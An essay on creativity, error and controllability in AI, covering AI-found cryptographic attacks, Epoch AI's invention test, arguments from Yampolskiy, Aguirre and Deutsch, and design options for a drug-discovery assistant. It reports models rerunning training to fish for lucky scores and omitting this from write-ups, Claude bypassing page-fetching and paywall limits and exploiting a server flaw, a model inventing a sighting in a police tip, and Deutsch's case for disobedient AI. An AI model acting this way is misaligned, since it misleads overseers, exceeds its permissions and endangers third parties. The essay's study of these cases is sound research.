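The first was an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message came from its stated sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could break the scheme faster. Mythos found such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, which researchers had not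 known was possible.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of Claude found a cryptographic attack while working as agents with access to published research and mathematical software. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours.

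The one mistake Anthropic describes here, rejecting a good idea, was an error in checking ideas rather than generating them. If the first agent had worked alone, it might have missed the discovery without saying anything false about HAWK's security. Popper warned against giving up a theory too easily for much the same reason. Anthropic does not say how many other ideas the agents tried and dropped.

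The final check was simple, because an attack either recovers the secret key or doesn't. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack.

The second attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. At first the model produced nothing useful because it had concluded that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and it wrote that there was "nothing easy to find". A researcher told it to look for new ideas, and later had to stop it from switching to an easier cipher. After several days it found a way to avoid guessing which of 256 values a hidden quantity had. The resulting attack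 is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

In this case, the false belief that the task was impossible delayed the discovery by discouraging guesses. This supports the premise that creativity requires proposing ideas before knowing whether they will work, since a model that proposed only what it already expected to succeed would not have attempted the task.

Nobody can run the AES attack, because the attacker would need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. At a billion messages a second, collecting them would take more than a quadrillion years. People therefore had to check the argument. The model took about a week to find and develop the attack, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic writes that verification had taken up the vast majority of its researchers' time on this work over the previous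 few months.

### Epoch AI's invention test

In machine learning research, guesses are easy to check, but the results are noisy. A researcher tests a training method by training a model with it and measuring the model's performance, and two runs of the same method give slightly different scores.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that used such scores. Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a way to train a language model further after its initial training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method humans had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

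Neither Sol's method nor Fable's came close to matching the human method's gain. By a generous estimate, Sol's achieved 35% of that gain, apparently by copying earlier techniques, but it also made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding score gains that didn't come from the method. Fable's method brought no improvement.

When the models made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved copy of a model during training. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how novel the methods were.

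Repetition can make even a fairly strict test unreliable. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good in any one run. After 20 independent runs, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who reports only that run is reporting a false discovery, even though the measurement is real. Rerunning a proof through the proof checker Lean doesn't create this problem, because Lean returns the same result for the same proof every time.

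However, these misleading reports are poor evidence that creativity causes error. Neither model had produced a comparable invention, so the errors occurred without much creativity. They also don't look like the result of loose association, because in the transcripts both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (raising a score without doing what it is supposed to measure), but they leave open how much was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

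Epoch also tried newer models that had probably seen the human method in training. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, began to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. The original researchers had reported that the method works, so this may be another good idea that an agent rejected too early, although a faulty implementation could also explain the negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

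The contrast with mathematics is not a controlled comparison, because both the models and the tasks differed. Epoch's researchers had to review each submission by hand to catch the inflated results.

### Fields without a strong checker

In these cases, a strong checker kept wrong guesses out of the final result, however many the system made, while weaker checking let some through. When a strong check isn't available, people can wait for a slow one, as Anthropic did with AES, or release work that might be wrong. OpenAI did the latter with much of its October collection. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". For some of the proofs in an earlier set of problems, OpenAI had people choose the best of a few attempts.

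Models can also check one another. Scientific American describes a successful proof for which the prompt told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents, and adds that combining many AIs this way is known to reduce false proofs and invented references. This is useful where no formal checker exists, but copies of one model may miss the same errors.

Some ideas, such as a historian's explanation of a war, may never get a decisive test. In fields like history, a creative machine will sometimes be wrong for the same reason creative people are. Its mistakes could still cause more trouble than theirs if it produced ideas much faster than anyone could test them.

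Lean also can't check whether a true result is valuable. In most of these discoveries, people had settled that in advance by choosing the problem. Leech and colleagues report that the October proofs included solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important. A solution to a problem that mathematicians have worked on for decades is clearly valuable. A general AI that chose its own problems would need another way to judge which were worth solving.

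### Association or systematic reasoning

The discoveries offer some evidence of remote association. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. As OpenAI explains, *n* points in a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A rescaled grid does slightly better, and for decades mathematicians widely believed that no arrangement could do much better than that. The model found one using algebraic number theory, which seems to have little to do with points in a plane. Mednick would have considered connecting such distant ideas a mark of creativity. Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't* reports that nine mathematicians verified the proof.

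Henry Yuen's work was the starting point for one of OpenAI's ten August results. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he calls the accompanying account of the model's reasoning interesting but opaque. It begins with a statement of the problem, followed by "a leap of intuition" about how to find a particular mathematical object and then elaborate calculations to show that the object works. Yuen thinks specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew the techniques between them, which would make the proof a good example of Boden's combinational creativity.

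But such accounts are weak evidence of how the model reached its idea. OpenAI calls them the model's narration of its thinking, and Willison notes that they are reconstructed from reasoning OpenAI did not publish. A leap in the narration may reflect a leap in the original reasoning, or the summary may have left out many pages of failed attempts. For the October release, OpenAI provided summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

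Anthropic released a fuller record for the AES attack, consisting of the model's reasoning from the session that produced the key idea. In that session, the model reviewed earlier agents' findings, read criticisms of their work, and proposed and rejected several ideas before reaching the one that succeeded. It then tested that idea mathematically and by computation. This looks more like methodical research than free association, although each new proposal may well have come from a resemblance to something the model had read. The project took about a billion tokens. The model produced several hundred million of them before the key idea appeared, then spent several more days turning the idea into the published attack.

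## Whether creative systems are less predictable and controllable

Anthropic's researchers could not have predicted the idea behind their model's attack on the weakened AES cipher, or they would not have needed the model. They wanted an unexpected idea, but they also had to stop the model from switching to an easier cipher, which was a small failure of control.

Some critics of the thesis fear that a machine built to associate loosely and make mistakes would be harder to predict in every respect, and so harder to control. Whether they are right depends on what they want to predict: the exact output, the outcome, or the limits the system will stay within.

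### Output, outcome and limits

Suppose a chess program always beats a certain amateur, and an engineer changes it so that it has a 5% chance of playing a random legal move each turn. In a game of 40 moves, the chance of at least one random move is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

The amateur was already poor at predicting the exact output, and the change makes little difference to that. Anyone who wants new ideas from a machine has to accept this kind of unpredictability, because a person who could write out the machine's next theorem in advance would already have the theorem.

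The outcome is affected more, because a random move may give away the queen, so the amateur will now win some games. But if the program looked ahead at the likely replies to each move and rejected any move that lost a piece, it would avoid most of the bad random moves, and only the errors it missed would make the result less certain.

Whether errors can take a system outside its limits depends on what enforces those limits. The engineer's program chooses from a list of legal moves, so even its worst move is legal. A language model that has learned chess only from written games has no such list. It learns which moves are legal and which are good from the same associations, so an error can produce an illegal move as easily as a weak one. The critics' fear is therefore justified for a system that relies on association to stay within its limits.

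### The general case from Yampolskiy and Aguirre

The best-known arguments that advanced AI is unpredictable don't depend on the AI making mistakes. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

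The proof has a small gap, because someone could work through the program's code by hand and arrive at each decision without being clever, although it might take her many lifetimes. The conclusion is still plausible as a claim about what people can do in practice.

This unpredictability concerns only exact decisions, however. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know which moves their programs would make, but did know they would try to win. He also cites "Vingean uncertainty", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which is the idea that as a program becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead. If this is right, reducing a capable system's errors may make its individual steps more surprising but its success easier to predict.

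Yampolskiy also relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a given output. But people can often decide this for a particular program. If the last step of a program replaces any number above 100 with 100, the program will never print 101, whatever the rest of the code does. Programmers can build in limits like this without understanding the ideas the program will produce. Writing a step that prevents all harmful actions is much harder.

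People can also predict some limits from physics and chemistry. One of Yampolskiy's sources gives the example of making gold from lead, which chemistry rules out with ordinary reagents however intelligent the system is. In less familiar fields, he warns, a system may use facts people don't know to form strategies whose success they wouldn't foresee. Even a system less capable than a person overall might do this if it searches possibilities that people handle badly. This is a serious problem for anyone writing a list of forbidden actions, because they can include only actions they have thought of.

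Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further and argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control easier systems. But even if such a superintelligence can't be controlled, a creative system with ordinary abilities may still be controllable. Yampolskiy leaves such cases for future work, though he describes a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe as fully controllable.

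He also says that deterministic systems, which always do the same thing from the same starting point, are much easier to control. This could be a reason not to build chance into a creative machine, but a machine that searches with pseudo-random numbers is still deterministic, and a deterministic program can be as hard to predict as Turing's program on the Manchester computer. Determinism mainly helps after something goes wrong, because engineers can replay the run exactly to look for the cause.

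In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) attributes AI's unpredictability to training. Unlike a conventional program, which follows instructions, an AI system learns to achieve a goal without anyone telling it how, and stores what it learns in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Aguirre asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. He worries most about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. His argument would apply equally to a system that never said anything false.

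However, people often control things they can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. This kind of control works only if the correction comes in time and can undo the damage. Aguirre expects superhuman systems to operate hundreds of times faster than people, which would leave little time to correct them.

A system can be too fast to control even if it isn't creative. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give the example of rapid automated trading, which contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" in 2010. They also consider human-like architectures one of the two most promising long-term approaches to making AGI safe, along with teaching machines human values, so concern about control doesn't always lead researchers to reject human-like minds.

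### Deutsch's argument for disobedience

David Deutsch reaches a more radical conclusion than Yampolskiy or Aguirre, and welcomes it. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that a true AGI would have to be able to disobey. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, as Popper held, and any other thinking thing must do the same.
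2. Nobody can know beforehand which ideas this process will need, so a general thinker must be able to consider every idea.
3. Goals are ideas too. A thinker invents them during the search and keeps improving them.
4. A general thinker therefore can't have a permanently fixed goal, and must be able to reject a goal that someone else has given it.

Deutsch uses chess to show the difference between AGI and existing AI. Since 1948, engineers have improved chess programs by restricting their search more and more to lines of play likely to lead to a win. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or invent a new game. He calls such a program a DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", and contrasts it with the ordinary computer, the "Totally Obedient Moron".

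He allows that this program could be deterministic. He says an AGI that used a random generator would still be an AGI if someone swapped in a pseudo-random one. Its choices would be hard to predict without running it, and nobody could prove from its initial state which thoughts it would never have. So the unpredictability he expects doesn't come from noise. It doesn't come from mistakes either, since a thinker with excellent judgment could have good reasons to change its goals.

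If Deutsch is right, the outcome becomes as hard to predict as the output. The amateur can predict the chess program's win only because the program's goal stays the same. She could not make that prediction about an opponent that might stop trying to win.

The most obvious objection is that freedom to think anything need not include freedom to do anything. A novelist can plan a murder in detail without committing one. In an earlier essay (Oxford Martin School, 2012), Deutsch warned that building programs whose "thinking" can't violate predetermined constraints would engineer away creativity. That warning is about limits on thought, and he accepts some limits on action, since he says that courts could fine a criminal AGI and so reduce its access to physical resources.

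Thought and action are harder to separate in research, because many ideas need experiments. A chemist who is allowed to think about any compound but not to make any will discover less. Limits on action therefore reduce creativity somewhat, but a laboratory that bans work on nerve gas can still do many other kinds of chemistry.

Deutsch would probably reply that an AGI is a person, and that people whose thinking is forcibly restricted are entitled to rebel and eventually do. If so, strict control of an AGI would be wrong and might not last. But this conclusion requires the machine to be a person, not just to be able to produce new and valuable things.

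Recent discoveries challenge Deutsch's view more directly. He wrote that constant, externally imposed rewards and punishments would be "poison" to an AGI, and that developers would have to give up training a program to meet a testable objective. Since then, language models trained to predict text and later rewarded for good answers have disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and found the exponent of matrix multiplication. Deutsch could reply that these models are not AGIs because people chose the problems. His account of AGI would survive, but he would be conceding that a system trained on fixed objectives can be creative in the usual sense.

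His own account of human origins also suggests that a fixed training criterion need not produce a mind with a fixed goal. He says the human brain evolved because preserving cultural knowledge benefited people's genes. Natural selection applied that criterion for hundreds of thousands of years and produced people who can choose to write operas or have no children. Training might do something similar to a machine. This weakens his case against training, but supports his view that developers can't be sure which goals training will produce.

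On 24 September 2025, Deutsch and Sam Altman discussed whether language models might solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman imagined a future GPT-8 that solved it and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would convince him.

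He still denies that people can test for AGI the way they test software. In his view, we know other people are general intelligences from their stories, including how they chose what mattered to them. But his answer implies that a trained language model could qualify.

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 only partly meet this standard, because people chose most of the problems. The story would also need checking, because a language model can easily produce a plausible account of why it became interested in quantum gravity, and OpenAI's narrations of its models' reasoning are reconstructions.

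### The AI safety paradox

Aliman, Yampolskiy and colleagues agree with Deutsch that some possible minds would be beyond ordinary control, but they see an advantage in that such minds might understand people well. They divide all AI systems into two types. A Type II system can consider what would happen if it acted differently, what it could have done and why, and they assume it would be conscious. All other systems are Type I, including every AI that existed when they wrote in 2020. Type II systems are not necessarily more intelligent or dangerous than Type I systems.

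Aliman and colleagues argue that people can make a Type I system fairly easy to control, but it won't understand enough to model human morality. A Type II system could understand morality, and might gradually come to share values with the people around it. But its behaviour would depend on knowledge it had not yet created, so nobody could control it by giving it ethical goals in advance. They call this the AI safety paradox and describe control and value alignment as "conjugate requirements", borrowing a term physicists use for pairs such as position and momentum, where measuring one more precisely leaves the other less certain.

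Aliman and colleagues offer the paradox as a metaphor rather than a theorem. One of its questionable assumptions is that a controllable system can't understand morality. Current language models can explain why most people would object to reading a friend's diary and discuss what someone should have done instead, yet their operators can still restrict the models' access or shut them down. Explaining a value is different from acting on it, and the models may not be conscious. Even so, the paradox's explanation for the poor alignment of Type I systems, that they lack understanding, looks weaker than it did in 2020.

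Contrary to another assumption, people can sometimes control a mind whose future knowledge they can't predict. A university doesn't know what its chemists will discover, but it can still decide who gets a key to the poison store. That restriction fails if a chemist discovers how to open the lock without a key. Control therefore depends on whether the limits are strong enough for the system's abilities, and a system can be creative without being able to bypass every limit.

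The paradox does describe a real conflict when an order and its purpose diverge. Suppose a passenger on a motorway tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys exactly will stop in traffic, while one that considers her safety will continue to the next lay-by. Yampolskiy argues in his paper on control that exact obedience is not a desirable kind of control, because orders can be ambiguous or contradictory. But the passenger may have smelled smoke and need to stop at once. When a system overrides an order for someone's own good, that person loses some control and benefits only if the system judges the situation correctly.

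Following an order usually serves its purpose. When it does, control and alignment can support each other, since a system that shares its users' aims has less reason to evade a limit, and the limit reduces the harm if the system has misunderstood those aims. Control and alignment do not have to trade off at a fixed rate, unlike the precision of position and momentum in physics.

### Random and systematic failure

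Aliman and colleagues distinguish harm that a Type II system does on purpose from harm it does by mistake. Purpose is hard to observe in a machine, but researchers can give a system the same task many times and measure whether it fails in the same way each time. Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual results and their own average. If error is the average squared distance from the right result, then

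error = bias² + variance.

Suppose three programs each try four times to set a room to 20 °C.

| Program | Temperatures set (°C) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 21, 25, 21, 25 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Programs A and B have the same error but need different remedies. Averaging several of B's settings brings the result close to 20, but averaging A's leaves it at 23. A is completely predictable, so its owner may be able to correct it by asking for 17. But a predictable system can also be harder to control than an erratic one. If A is designed to keep the room at 23 whatever she asks for, it will turn the heating back up each time she turns it down.

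Random slips in association would add variance. A fixed wrong goal would add bias, and so would a mistaken association that a model makes every time, such as a common misconception.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether errors come mainly from bias or variance as tasks get longer and models get larger. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of error due to variance, as in the last column of the table. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of squared distances.

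The models' error-incoherence was higher on questions where they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning might only reflect a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They split the answers at the median reasoning length, and the longer half was considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate. In the programming tasks, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

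Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call that rise noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The larger networks seemed to learn the right objective before they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

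Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, outcomes will become harder to predict on long tasks, as the critics of error-prone machines fear. But behaviour can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of the error. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, 50% of it due to variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, 80% of it due to variance. The larger model's variance is 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the small model.

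*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a related objection. The paper's measure would rate a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as almost completely incoherent and a rock as perfectly coherent, so a high incoherence score does little to show that a model won't pursue goals people don't want.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison of long and short reasoning on the same question. A long argument may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The result might then reflect the questions rather than models becoming less coherent as they reason. This seems a fair objection to the causal claim, though it doesn't dispute the correlation.

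Hägele and colleagues also reduced variance by averaging the probabilities from several of one model's answers. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the average of 32 answers would have about one thirty-second of the variance of one. Bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't usually undo one action and try another. For example, an agent usually can't take back an email it has sent.

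The study doesn't rule out that bias will matter more in future. Its tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives suited those tasks reasonably well. They worry that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, the resulting bias could dominate as the model becomes more capable. The tasks also didn't require creativity. In creative writing, as with the similes about the moon, answers can vary a great deal without being wrong.

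### Inventive ways round a restriction

Some misbehaviour happens because a system is good at finding solutions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases involving its model Claude. In some, Claude used URL shorteners, which give a web page a second, shorter address, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.

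Such workarounds got Claude past the obstacle, so they were not wrong guesses. They may not have been very original, as people have long used shortened addresses to evade filters. But they required the ability to find another route when the obvious one is closed, which is what people want in a creative problem-solver. A version of Claude that made fewer mistakes might have found more workarounds. The outcome was in a sense predictable, because Claude kept pursuing its task, but people failed to predict which limits it would respect.

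In another group of cases, which does involve falsehood, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a version of the model, sent a police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had seen nobody. This invented statement would have been harmless in a detective story, but the police might have acted on it.

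Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It identified two recurring problems in those earlier incidents. Claude showed recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

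Claude's misreading of that evidence seems to have been systematic. If the error had been purely random, Claude would also sometimes have mistaken a simulated website for a real one and become too cautious. A systematic error fits poorly with the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect. But a list of incidents can't show how often a model would fail if it repeated the same task many times, so it can't establish whether bias or variance dominates.

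After the October cases, Anthropic stopped giving Claude live web access in internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company could do this without predicting Claude's next workaround, but it gave up whatever it could have learned from testing Claude on the live web.

Developers usually test a model to predict which limits it will respect, but these tests can mislead. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six had lower success rates in the tests than in comparable real situations, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test.

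Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the test's purpose improved them substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. These models were misjudging what the testers wanted, so their scores alone would have led a developer to underestimate how well they respected limits in real use.

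## Design choices: where a system may err and where it may not

Suppose a company builds an assistant to find drugs for a liver disease. The assistant proposes compounds for a laboratory to test, and it also tells doctors which compounds are safe for patients. A useless proposal wastes one test, which costs, say, $1,000. A false statement that a compound is safe could kill someone. The company can tolerate many useless proposals but almost no false statements about safety, so it needs to know which of these errors each design prevents.

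### A free generator behind a strict checker

In this design, the generator may propose anything, but the system releases only what a checker accepts. Wrong guesses stay inside the system, as they did in the mathematical discoveries that came with computer-checked proofs.

Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 compounds, of which ten work. Testing them all would cost $1 million. If a screening program passes nine of the ten good compounds and a tenth of the 990 bad ones, the laboratory has to test only 108, for $108,000, but the program rejects one good compound.

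The company can't make its checker as strict as a mathematician's. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that checking a candidate in mathematics costs almost nothing, but a biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

A strong checker covers every case. If developers test a sorting program on ten lists, a generator can pass by storing the ten answers. A proof checker would accept the program only with a proof that it sorts every possible list. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the British government research agency ARIA, gives this as the reason a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests.

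It also helps if the checker is simple. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for ARIA's programme on the subject, Ammann proposes leaving the search to AI while the checker "stays small and trusted". One way is to have the AI find a certificate, a mathematical object that guarantees some property and is far easier to check than to find. For example, suppose a controller halves a motor's deviation from its set speed every second. The square of the deviation then falls to a quarter of its value every second, whatever the starting speed, which proves that the motor will settle. Finding a similar quantity for a power grid may take an enormous search, but a much simpler program can check it.

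Even a perfect checker can enforce the wrong rule. If a hospital wants its patients sorted by urgency but the specification requires sorting by name, a program proved to meet the specification will still sort them by name. Ammann expects people's trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, so the programme also funds tools that help people examine them.

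A weak checker gets worse when the generator learns from it. Suppose the screening program overrates large molecules, and the developers reward the generator whenever a compound passes. The generator will learn to propose large molecules, and the share of useless compounds that pass could rise from 10% to, say, 80%, even though the program hasn't changed. If the program still passes nine good compounds, the laboratory has to test 801 compounds instead of 108.

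The developers can guard against this by keeping a second check that they never use for training. The laboratory test could be that check, but if they train on its results, the generator may learn to exploit its flaws too. For example, if the test measures light, the generator may propose compounds that glow by themselves.

This design restricts creativity less than most, because the generator can try anything. It loses only the good ideas that the checker rejects.

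### Errors on purpose

Some designers want the generator to make more errors, not fewer. Peng and Mao (2025), in *E.A.R.T.H*, describe a system that treats a language model's errors as raw material for advertising slogans. It has five stages:

1. **Error generation.** Llama 2 writes slogans at a temperature of 1.3 instead of 0.7.
2. **Amplification.** A program picks 15 of the more unusual slogans, and the model rewrites each one five times at a temperature of 1.5.
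3. **Refinement.** A formula scores the 75 rewrites, and the highest-scoring ones go forward.
4. **Transformation.** The model turns these into short final slogans, such as "Grow Ideas. Bloom Futures." An image generator illustrates some of them.
5. **Feedback.** People rate the results. Peng and Mao suggest using the ratings to improve the system but have not yet done so.

The formula is

score = 0.4 × novelty + 0.4 × surprise + 0.2 × relevance.

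Novelty is how much the slogan's meaning differs from the original text's, surprise is how improbable its words are under the model, and relevance is how well the slogan still fits the original text.

Slogans written at the ordinary temperature scored 1.179 on average, and those written at the higher one scored 1.244. With 25 slogans in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). The average rose to 1.898 after selection and to 2.010 in the final slogans. Peng and Mao accept that errors alone were not enough, but they conclude that a process built around errors enhances creativity.

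But the system selected slogans with the same formula that Peng and Mao then used to measure the improvement. If someone rolls 75 dice and keeps the 20 highest, the average rises from 3.5 to about 5.6, though the dice are no better. The formula also depends mostly on surprise. A slogan with a novelty of 0.2, a surprise of 3 and a relevance of 0.85 scores 1.45, and 1.2 of that comes from surprise. Gibberish could score well because its words are improbable.

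Five people rated 50 of the system's slogans, mostly between 3.8 and 4.2 out of 5, but Peng and Mao report no ratings of ordinary slogans for comparison. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the errors helped.

It is also doubtful that these were errors. One of the slogans from the error stage, "Elevate Beyond the Ordinary", is not false, or even very unusual. Peng and Mao extend their argument to drug discovery, where they say some "hallucinated" molecules have looked promising in simulations. But a molecule that nobody has made is only a candidate. The system makes a false claim if it says that the molecule exists or that it cured someone.

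The drug company could still borrow the idea of using different temperatures for different tasks. It could raise the temperature when the assistant proposes compounds, though not so high that most of them break the chemical requirements. It would have no reason to raise it when the assistant reports safety trial results.

### Separate modes for invention and fact

A design with separate modes lets the system invent things in one mode and holds it to the facts in the other. The simplest way to set this up is for the company to instruct the assistant to speculate when it suggests compounds and to state only established facts when it discusses safety. This takes almost no work, but it relies on the model to keep the two modes apart.

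Glazer and colleagues found that some of the parts that support creative writing in two small models also contribute to factual errors, which is a reason to doubt that an instruction is enough. Banerjee and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since strengthening the layers associated with creativity increased the variety of a model's programs without reducing the share that worked. However, classifiers trained on Llama's programs did not improve Qwen-Coder's variety, while classifiers trained on Qwen-Coder's own programs did, so developers might have to repeat the work for every new model. Because the experiment tested programs and not factual claims, it also doesn't show that a model can be inventive in one mode and factually reliable in the other.

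A company can avoid much of the problem by routing requests to different systems. For example, it can send requests for new compounds to a language model and questions about known side effects to a database of trial results. The database may contain mistakes, but it doesn't generate plausible descriptions of trials that never took place.

Routing becomes difficult when a request needs both modes. If a doctor asks for a new compound that is safe during pregnancy, the language model may supply the compound and an invented assurance that it is safe in the same sentence. The company could have the system split the request, so that the model proposes the compound and a search of the database shows that nobody has tested it in pregnant women.

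Separate modes also need labels that stay with their output outside the system. If a researcher copies a speculative paragraph into a report without its heading, readers may mistake it for an established result.

None of this should reduce creativity much, provided that the inventive mode can still use the facts. A generator without access to the results of earlier trials would waste tests on compounds that had already failed.

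### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to leave a question unanswered when it is too unsure. Kalai, Vempala and their colleagues proposed a scoring rule that deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so a guess is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above *t*.

The drug company needs two very different values of *t*. For the statement that a compound is safe, it might set *t* at 0.999, so that a wrong answer loses 999 points. If a working compound is worth $100,000 to the company and a test costs $1,000, a proposed compound is worth testing whenever its chance of success is above 1%. The company could therefore set *t* at 0.01 for proposals, so that a wrong one loses about a hundredth of a point.

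If the company used 0.999 for both, the assistant would stay silent about any compound it wasn't nearly certain of, and the search would stop. If the company used 0.01 for both, the assistant would call compounds safe even when they probably weren't. So rewarding "I don't know" doesn't have to reduce creativity, but applying one standard to every kind of output probably would.

A blank answer also omits information a doctor may need, such as whether the risk is 2% or 40%. The company could instead ask for probabilities and score them. One common penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A model minimizes its average penalty by stating the true probability.

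For rare harms, though, the incentive is very weak. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a model that puts the risk at zero scores only one-millionth of a point worse on average. A logarithmic penalty avoids this problem because it becomes infinite when something happens that the model had given zero probability.

Even with good scoring, the assistant can be confident and wrong about a new type of compound, because developers can score it only on compounds whose effects are already known. If the assistant usually warns of dangers, doctors may also take a missing warning as reassurance, so the company should have the system treat a blank as a reason not to give the drug.

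### Reproducible output

At a temperature of 0, a program always chooses the most likely next word, so the same question should always get the same answer. In practice, the answers often differ, partly because of rounding.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which yields 0 because the 0.1 is too small to change the stored sum. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 yields 0.1. A language model does a huge number of additions for each word. When two words have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

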